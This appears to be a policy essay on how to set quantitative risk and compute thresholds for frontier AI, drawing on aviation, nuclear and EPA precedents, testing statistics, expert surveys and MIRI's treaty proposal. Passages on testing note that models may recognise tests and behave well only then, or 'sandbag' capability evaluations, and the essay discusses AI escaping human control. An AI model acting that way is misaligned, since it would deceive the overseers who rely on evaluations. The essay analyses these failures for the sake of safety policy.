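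We can't tell how strict a limit is without knowing how much activity it covers. One tolerance suggested as an example for language models is at most a 10 per cent chance a year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure allows a similar annual risk, though it looks far stricter. With 10,000 airliners in the air at any time, it allows each type of failure about once every 11 years, which is close to 10 per cent a year. The two figures describe different harms, however, and an attack on a power grid could be far worse than a crash.

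Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 7 per cent for this part of its policy because the policy only implies how much risk the company would accept. There is also no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

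Many companies instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the baseline can be human performance, the world before AI, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model. If a company allows each new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth new model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release passed. One good reason to want a fixed limit on total risk is that it would prevent this gradual increase.

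### What the risk models have produced

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Modest changes in these factors therefore compound, as do errors in estimating them. If AI raised all four by half, expected damage would be about five times as high.

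Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead attackers, but Murray and colleagues also suspect a flaw in the method, because the simulated estimates sometimes had much narrower ranges than the baseline.

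In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, human and simulated experts largely agreed on the probability of each step. They disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. When the inputs were multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could identify the inputs they disagree about, which is hard with a label such as "high risk".

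Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the release of a single powerful model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other inputs were mostly their own judgements. The result scales with the starting figure, so it changes a great deal with the assumptions.

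| Assumption | Added harm a year |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion without AI | About $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion without AI | About $136 billion |
| Defenders cancel out all the added phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware | About $18 billion |

The estimate in every row is far above $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law, which Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. But as they acknowledge, California's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from many small frauds. The estimates are therefore decent evidence that a public release would do a lot of damage, but very weak evidence about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

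The lowest threshold proposed for cyberattacks requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed budget and number of attempts. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. Although the project set out to derive thresholds from expected harm, it ended up defending this one on the basis of capability.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't support any numeric threshold. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. Existing tests of AI mostly cover the early stages, which depend on information, and no agreed tests exist for stabilising a pathogen or spreading it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that reliable estimates are lacking for rare, high-impact events of this kind.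 Estimates are most reliable for fraud, where a limit on deaths matters least.

### Missing records and adaptable attackers

AI companies, researchers, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison between those industries and AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of the discussion, covers the comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants argued that frontier AI keeps changing, has little history of incidents, and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

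The reply shows that an industry can start work on limits before it has a long record. But when American regulators published their safety goals in 1986, the country's power companies had been running reactors for almost thirty years. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so each year of operation is evidence about the next. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a good record for one model is limited evidence about a more capable successor.

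The records that do exist are a poor sample. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. In cybercrime, attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. An analyst who knows of 50 successful attacks but not how many were attempted can't calculate a success rate.

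Attackers also respond to defences and look for the weakest part of a network, whereas mechanical faults in an aircraft do not. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. A risk model based on the old method soon becomes outdated. Safeguards on an AI model have the same problem. If they block 99 of 100 known ways to extract dangerous instructions, attackers will share the hundredth, and the safeguards may then fail almost every time.

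### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose a developer ignores attackers and wants to show only that its model rarely fails by itself. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Mantel and Bryan used the same reasoning for their mice, with a stricter confidence level. Small samples with some failures are just as uninformative. When a model completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, Anterola and colleagues calculated that its true success rate could be between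 about 3 and 56 per cent.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers, because they can copy a model and test it millions of times. Three million trials may be cheap if each is a short question, but they would cost $300 million if each is a long task that costs $100. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. A service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

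The trials also have to represent real use, which is much harder than running a large number of them. Three million ordinary coding tasks reveal little about what a model will do when it controls a bank's computers. If the tests are slight variations on 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials.

Even a large and varied set of tests gives weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of three million tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 30,000 tests are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The developer won't know which 30,000 they were. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper bound. A model that mistakes real work for a test may behave well there too, which helps a little.

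Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, raise a related problem with capability tests. A capable model may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, so that its developers think it is below a threshold. They report that researchers who caught models behaving in worrying ways have sometimes also found signs that the models tried to hide it. Aircraft parts and reactors don't deceive the people testing them, so older industries have no established method for dealing with this.

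### What a list of risks leaves out

Collman and colleagues published their essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but the essay gives only their own views. They examined five AI companies' safety policies, dated from December 2023 to March 2025. Each policy identified particular dangers and described what the company would do about them, but none estimated the total risk, which also includes dangers that nobody had thought of or that tests had missed.

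In mature industries, they argue, engineers assume that they have overlooked something important and design for it. The petroleum industry distinguishes risks that a company has formally documented from those it hasn't, and uses accident investigations to try to document more of them. An AI company that guards only against the dangers on its list in effect treats all others as negligible. Their example is Anthropic's policy, which left extremely persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand it well enough, though that doesn't show the risk is small.

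Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish figures for how much risk they think they are causing, how reliable their safeguards are and how much remaining risk they accept, even if these figures are guesses. Collman and colleagues think that superintelligent AI built with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest figures to show that the companies should stop.

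The review is right that a list of known dangers can't support a claim about total risk. But adding a figure for unknown dangers doesn't solve the evidence problem. One company might estimate that risk at 0.1 per cent and a critic at 50 per cent, and neither would have a record of similar cases to support the estimate. Publishing the figures would still be useful, because a company that accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe should have to say so, but it would not let a regulator check whether 5 per cent was correct. Several of the policies have also changed since the review, so its criticism of particular companies is partly out of date.

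### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Aviation regulators could correct a bad limit after accidents, but nobody could correct one after a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control over AI. A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk of such a catastrophe is low. If companies had released 100 frontier models without one, the same calculation would put the upper bound on the risk at 3 per cent per release, even assuming all 100 models were equally dangerous. Later models will probably be more capable, so the real bound is weaker.

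Existing limits also give wildly different answers for an event this large. If it would kill everyone, each person's risk of death equals the probability of the event, so the usual limit of one in a million a year for an individual would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. Limits on large accidents are much stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which sets the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 10^-5 / N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 10^-9. For 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million and the limit is

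10^-5 / (8 × 10^8)² ≈ 1.6 × 10^-23

Dutch regulators presumably never meant the rule to extend that far. But a government that wants to copy existing practice has no obvious reason to choose a limit of one in a million over a limit about 6 × 10^16 times smaller, and no test could show that an AI system met the smaller limit.

### Compton's three in a million

One scientist supposedly did set a limit on the risk of destroying the world. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and burn up the planet. In the summer of 1942, according to Physics Today, J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the danger with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Nautilus reports that they decided to continue, for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, while trying to quantify the risk.

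The limit comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In Buck's account, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk destroying humanity. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that he would not go ahead if the danger was greater than three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower.

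Buck's account of this is doubtful. The interview appeared about seventeen years after the discussions, and later versions of the story depend on it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought a chain reaction very unlikely. When the science writer John Horgan asked him about the bomb test of July 1945, Bethe claimed he had been completely certain that the atmosphere would not catch fire (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Horgan writes in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Compton "allegedly" gave Buck the odds.

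The number has also changed in the retelling, and the highest and lowest versions differ by a factor of 90. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited three in a million in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might still destroy the planet, and Bethe wrote a rebuttal. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, nine times lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which revived the story for AI, gives 3 × 10^-5, ten times higher than Buck's figure.

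*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes the story as apocryphal but borrows the name. Its "Compton constant" is the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. The name is a useful reminder to estimate this probability before building such a system, but it doesn't establish an acceptable value. Even if Compton did choose three in a million, there is no record of why. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that probability amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations who would never have lived.

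The bomb was also an easier case than AI. Physicists had equations for nuclear reactions, so they could calculate, without starting a fire in the atmosphere, whether it would sustain itself. Nobody yet has comparable equations for what a superintelligent AI would do. Even for the bomb, if one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of three in a million doesn't show that the true risk is that low.

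## Methods for setting a threshold and what each needs

No limit from another industry can be applied to advanced AI without changes, so a regulator who wants a principled number has to derive one. The methods differ mainly in what the regulator must already know.

### Balancing the costs of error

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × L. The safeguard is worth requiring when that is more than C, or in other words when

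p > C / L

The threshold probability for a $5 million safeguard is 0.5 per cent if the loss it would prevent is $1 billion, and 5 in a million if the loss is $1 trillion. If the safeguard would work only half the time, both thresholds double.

Each measure has its own threshold. If banning a model would cost its users $500 million, a ban makes sense against a $1 billion loss only when the probability of that loss exceeds 50 per cent, and against a $1 trillion loss only when it exceeds 0.05 per cent. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss should therefore get the $5 million safeguard but stay on the market.

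The rule produces a probability, so a law that sets its threshold in compute also needs a curve linking the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.1 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 operations and rises fivefold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the rule produces a probability of 0.5 per cent, the threshold belongs at 10^26 operations. An analyst who thinks all the chances of loss are five times lower would put it at 10^27. The same disagreement moves the threshold further when risk rises more slowly with compute. If risk only doubles with every tenfold increase, the threshold moves by a factor of about 200 instead of 10.

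Nobody has measured such a curve for AI. The cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues is for models about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. This estimate gives one uncertain point on a curve for ability, and a regulator would still have to connect ability to compute.

Some dangers may have no probability to estimate. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, the Harvard law professor Vermeule (2017) criticises a federal appeals court for suggesting that nuclear regulators must weigh the probability of each harm from spent fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks nobody has any basis for such probabilities.

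The rule also becomes unhelpful when L is enormous. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the threshold for a $5 million safeguard would be a probability of about 6 in 100 billion. No developer could show that its model's risk was below that, so the rule would require every model to have every safeguard that might help.

### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

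A regulator could instead start with the total risk that society will accept and divide it up. Campos and colleagues call this total a risk budget. A developer that concentrates on coding might allocate more of its budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for continual monitoring of AI risk, splits the risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. The total risk must not exceed the sum of the three allowances. However, the causes of harm are hard to separate. For example, a dataset of virus genomes may be dangerous mainly because somebody can train a model on it, and it isn't obvious which allowance that risk should count against.

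The table works through one budget, from an acceptable risk to a compute threshold. Every input is invented.

| Step | Invented input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the acceptable yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-3 |
| Divide it among developers | 5 developers | 2 × 10^-4 each |
| Divide each share among models | 4 models per developer | 5 × 10^-5 each |
| Divide again among kinds of harm | 5 kinds | 10^-5 for biological attacks using one model |
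| Divide by the groups that would attempt such an attack each year | 20 groups | The model may add 5 × 10^-7 to each group's chance of success |
| Find the test score at which a model adds that much | 60 per cent, with the added chance rising tenfold for every 20 points | A capability threshold of 60 per cent |
| Find the compute that produces that score | 10^26, with every tenfold increase adding 20 points | A compute threshold of 10^26 operations |

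The answer is less exact than it looks. Suppose the number of groups could be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction, the link between scores and attacks by a factor of 10, and the link between compute and scores by a factor of 3. In this example the added risk is proportional to compute, so each error moves the threshold by the same factor. If all three errors go the same way, they move it by a factor of 120, so the right threshold could be anywhere from about 8 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^28.

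Independent errors usually cancel partly. Combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 18 either way, or a range from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^27. The European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26 both fall within this range, so the calculation couldn't be used to choose between them.

It does show which research would help most. If trials with real people cut the uncertainty about how test scores relate to attacks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, the overall uncertainty would fall from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. Knowing exactly how compute relates to test scores would reduce it only to a factor of about 15.

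A risk model can also have the wrong structure. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage of a biological attack, because an attacker has to complete them all. But an attacker may have several ways to complete one stage. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. An analyst who considers only one route would understate the risk by almost two-thirds.

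The method also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which companies have mostly avoided doing. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments that included setting thresholds for intolerable risk. One policy, to which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives partial credit, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies a severity but no probability, so it doesn't provide a total acceptable risk for the method to divide.

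This method can be very slow, even with a clear instruction from lawmakers. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and set standards for them with "an ample margin of safety". According to a court opinion on FindLaw, the agency listed only eight pollutants in the next eighteen years.

### Ranking models or developers

A regulator could rank developers by how capable their models are on a shared set of tests and cover the top five, without having to estimate danger. Updating the list every year would keep the rule current without any change to the law.

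An agency could justify the number five if it had enough skilled evaluators to examine five developers properly, whereas few of the compute thresholds came with any reason for their exact value. Ranking also suits a regulator who wants early warning, since new abilities tend to appear first in the best models.

But a rank doesn't measure absolute danger. If ten developers have models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, a top-five rule exempts half of them, and if no model could, the rule still applies in full to five developers. A regulator could fix this by also covering any model above a fixed level of ability, but would then need another method to choose that level.

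Developers would also lose the early certainty that drew lawmakers to compute thresholds. A company can't know before a training run whether its model will come fifth or sixth, because that depends on rivals' unreleased models. The difference between fifth and sixth place may be smaller than the error in the tests. If the regulator ranked models instead of developers, one company could fill the list with five versions of the same model.

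### Asking experts

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how to set thresholds. They invited 379 people, 268 from an OECD expert network and the rest other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

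The experts agreed most on the qualities of a good threshold and the dangers in setting one. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a system had crossed it (1.56), and they thought conflicts of interest could influence the choice of threshold (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42), and preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

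There was much less agreement on how to justify a particular threshold.

| Statement | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Capability thresholds should draw on threat models, which describe how harm could happen | 1.05 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
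| Scaling laws should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The experts wanted reasons for a threshold but had no clear favourite among the methods for finding them. Only about 130 people answered each question, and the scores for expert opinion, other industries and cost-benefit analysis are too close to rank.

They were neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. But they strongly agreed that it should lead to closer examination (1.49).

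Respondents disagreed about compute more than about any other subject. People from the private sector gave an average score of −0.17 to using compute to decide which systems need further scrutiny, while everyone else gave it 0.79. The gap may exist partly because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but companies may also know more about how poorly compute predicts ability.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds were desirable. The bigger limitation for a regulator is that they asked what thresholds should be like and what to base them on, but not what the numbers should be, so their 98 average scores don't provide a threshold.

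Other researchers have asked experts for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 participants considered 24 risks from AI. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 per cent for every risk, and above 10 per cent for five, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards.

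Estimates that high would exceed most risk budgets. A single 5 per cent risk, even spread over 20 years, is about 1 in 400 a year, while the hypothetical budget above allowed 1 in 1,000 for all risks combined. A regulator who believed the experts would have to stop AI development or accept a much larger budget.

The way a regulator combines experts' estimates can also determine whether it requires a safeguard. Suppose five experts put the chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The average is 0.22 per cent and the median is 0.01 per cent. A $5 million safeguard is justified if the chance is above 0.05 per cent, so the regulator would require it if it used the average but not the median. If the experts had a record of forecasting similar events, the regulator could give more weight to the accurate ones, but nobody has such a record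 for AI catastrophes.

### MIRI's argument for 10^24

MIRI has published its reasons for a particular number, which few lawmakers have done. Its draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require advance approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

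The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI believed that even the much larger frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run of 10^24 operations would cost around $1 million.

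MIRI then allows for the one or two years it expects a treaty to take. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, though it thinks the recent decline has been much faster. Once the treaty took effect, its restrictions on research would slow the decline, so the threshold should keep matching the same level of ability better than one in an ordinary law would.

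Practical concerns also affect where thresholds are set. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. A group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24, which gives inspectors time to notice, although MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor groups that small.

The rest of the argument is for a safety margin. MIRI says that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

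A rough calculation can separate the margin from the evidence. Suppose the largest model that MIRI considered harmless used 10^26 operations. After two years of threefold improvements, a developer could get the same ability from

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

so the evidence would support a ban at about 10^25, and the remaining factor of 11 is margin. If the improvement is sixfold a year, the evidence supports about 2.8 × 10^24, and the margin is less than 3.

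Uncertainty is a good reason to have a margin, but it doesn't determine the size, and the same argument would support a threshold of 10^23. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would give up a great deal of value, so choosing the margin means weighing that value against the chance of disaster. That requires the cost-of-error rule, which needs a curve we don't have. MIRI calls 10^24 its best guess and says the world would be gambling on it.

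Somebody worried about job losses might want a threshold so low that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones. MIRI's threshold is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is still well beyond current models. MIRI still recommends staying below the frontier because it doesn't know how far away superintelligence is.

Stating the reasons like this lets a critic challenge a specific part of the argument. Evidence that an existing model was already dangerous would undermine the starting point, and evidence of faster algorithmic progress would use up the margin. A critic of California's 10^26 threshold can't do this, because the lawmakers didn't say which evidence it depends on.

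### Defending a number that nobody can derive

None of these methods yields an exact value for advanced AI, but it may still be rational to choose one. Vermeule distinguishes first-order reasons, which support one option over the others (such as 10^25 over 2 × 10^25), from second-order reasons, which support making some choice because having no rule would be worse. He argues that when first-order reasons don't settle the choice, an agency can rationally choose arbitrarily, even by flipping a coin, and courts should accept the result.

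His main example is a desert lizard. The US Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether it was a threatened species after researchers had discredited the usual way of counting it. The Secretary decided it wasn't, and a court overturned the decision for lack of evidence, though there was no evidence for the opposite decision either. The dissenting judge thought that if both sides were guessing, the court might as well defer to the government.

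Vermeule offers some signs that reasons can't settle a choice. One is that a critic could make the same complaint about the opposite choice. Another is that experts still disagree after looking at the evidence. The choice between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 shows both signs. The choice between 10^25 and 10^21 doesn't show the first, because a critic could object that 10^21 would cover a huge number of small, harmless models, and that objection doesn't apply to 10^25.

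Vermeule also rejects the idea that uncertainty always calls for caution. A decision maker can put any weight on the worst case, from none to all. Suppose a strict limit on AI would cost between $1 trillion and $3 trillion in lost benefits, and a loose one would cause between nothing and $10 trillion in damage. With a weight of α on the worst case and the rest on the best case, the weighted cost in trillions is 1 + 2α for the strict limit and 10α for the loose one, so the strict limit is better if α is above one-eighth. Vermeule thinks no theory of rational choice can tell an agency what α should be.

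This is a fair challenge to MIRI, because a ban could also have a terrible worst case, such as forgoing a cure for a deadly disease. The challenge is much weaker against a low screening threshold. If crossing the threshold only triggers a $1 million review, the worst result of setting it too low is many unnecessary reviews, so being cautious clearly means choosing a lower number.

US courts give agencies some freedom in where they set a threshold. When the D.C. Circuit (2003) reviewed how federal regulators had classified natural gas facilities, it asked whether their dividing line fell within a "zone of reasonableness", not whether it was "precisely right". In May 2025 the Supreme Court used a similar phrase about environmental reviews, according to National Law Review.

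The freedom to choose a number has limits. The EPA had limited refiners to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, and argued that it needed to show only that lead was harmful and that the rule would reduce it. The court replied that this reasoning would justify any number (opinion reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The EPA had to explain why 1.10 was appropriate, although it didn't need a strong reason for preferring it to a slightly higher or lower figure.

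The EPA could meet that demand because it had data. As the use of lead in petrol fell by about half between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 16 micrograms per decilitre to less than 10. The agency estimated that the new limit would cut lead use in 1990 by 58 per cent, and that a looser limit for small refiners would add back 3.8 billion grams of lead a year. The court upheld the 1.10 standard.

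The argument that large models may be dangerous and the rule covers large models is the same one that the court rejected. It would support a threshold of 10^23 as well as one of 10^27.

The most serious objection to defending arbitrary numbers is that it can excuse a value that is wrong by orders of magnitude. In the petrol case, the alternatives to 1.10 were only slightly different, but in the invented risk budget, the plausible range for the threshold ran from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^27, a factor of more than 300. If a regulator sets the threshold near the top of that range and the right value is near the bottom, many dangerous models will fall below it. People would still be harmed, even though nobody could have derived the right value.

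The defence works well for choosing between nearby numbers but badly for choosing the order of magnitude. A regulator who relies on it should publish the full range, with the evidence for each end, and say which part of the choice is a guess. A wider range weakens the case for attaching a ban to any single number inside it.

Vermeule adds that an agency can't plead uncertainty when it could cheaply find out more. He agrees with a court that made the National Park Service study the effects of extra cruise ships in Glacier Bay, because the record showed inexpensive studies were available. A government that sets an AI threshold without paying for trials of how much models help attackers is in a similar position, at least if those trials cost little compared with the losses at stake.

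An agency might also claim that reasons have run out when it is really responding to lobbying. Vermeule answers that agencies can hide their motives under any method, and that courts can use the usual remedies, such as making an agency decide on a formal record or answer public comments. But those remedies apply to agencies. When a legislature writes a threshold into a statute, as California did with 10^26, courts don't demand the kind of explanation that the EPA had to give for 1.10.
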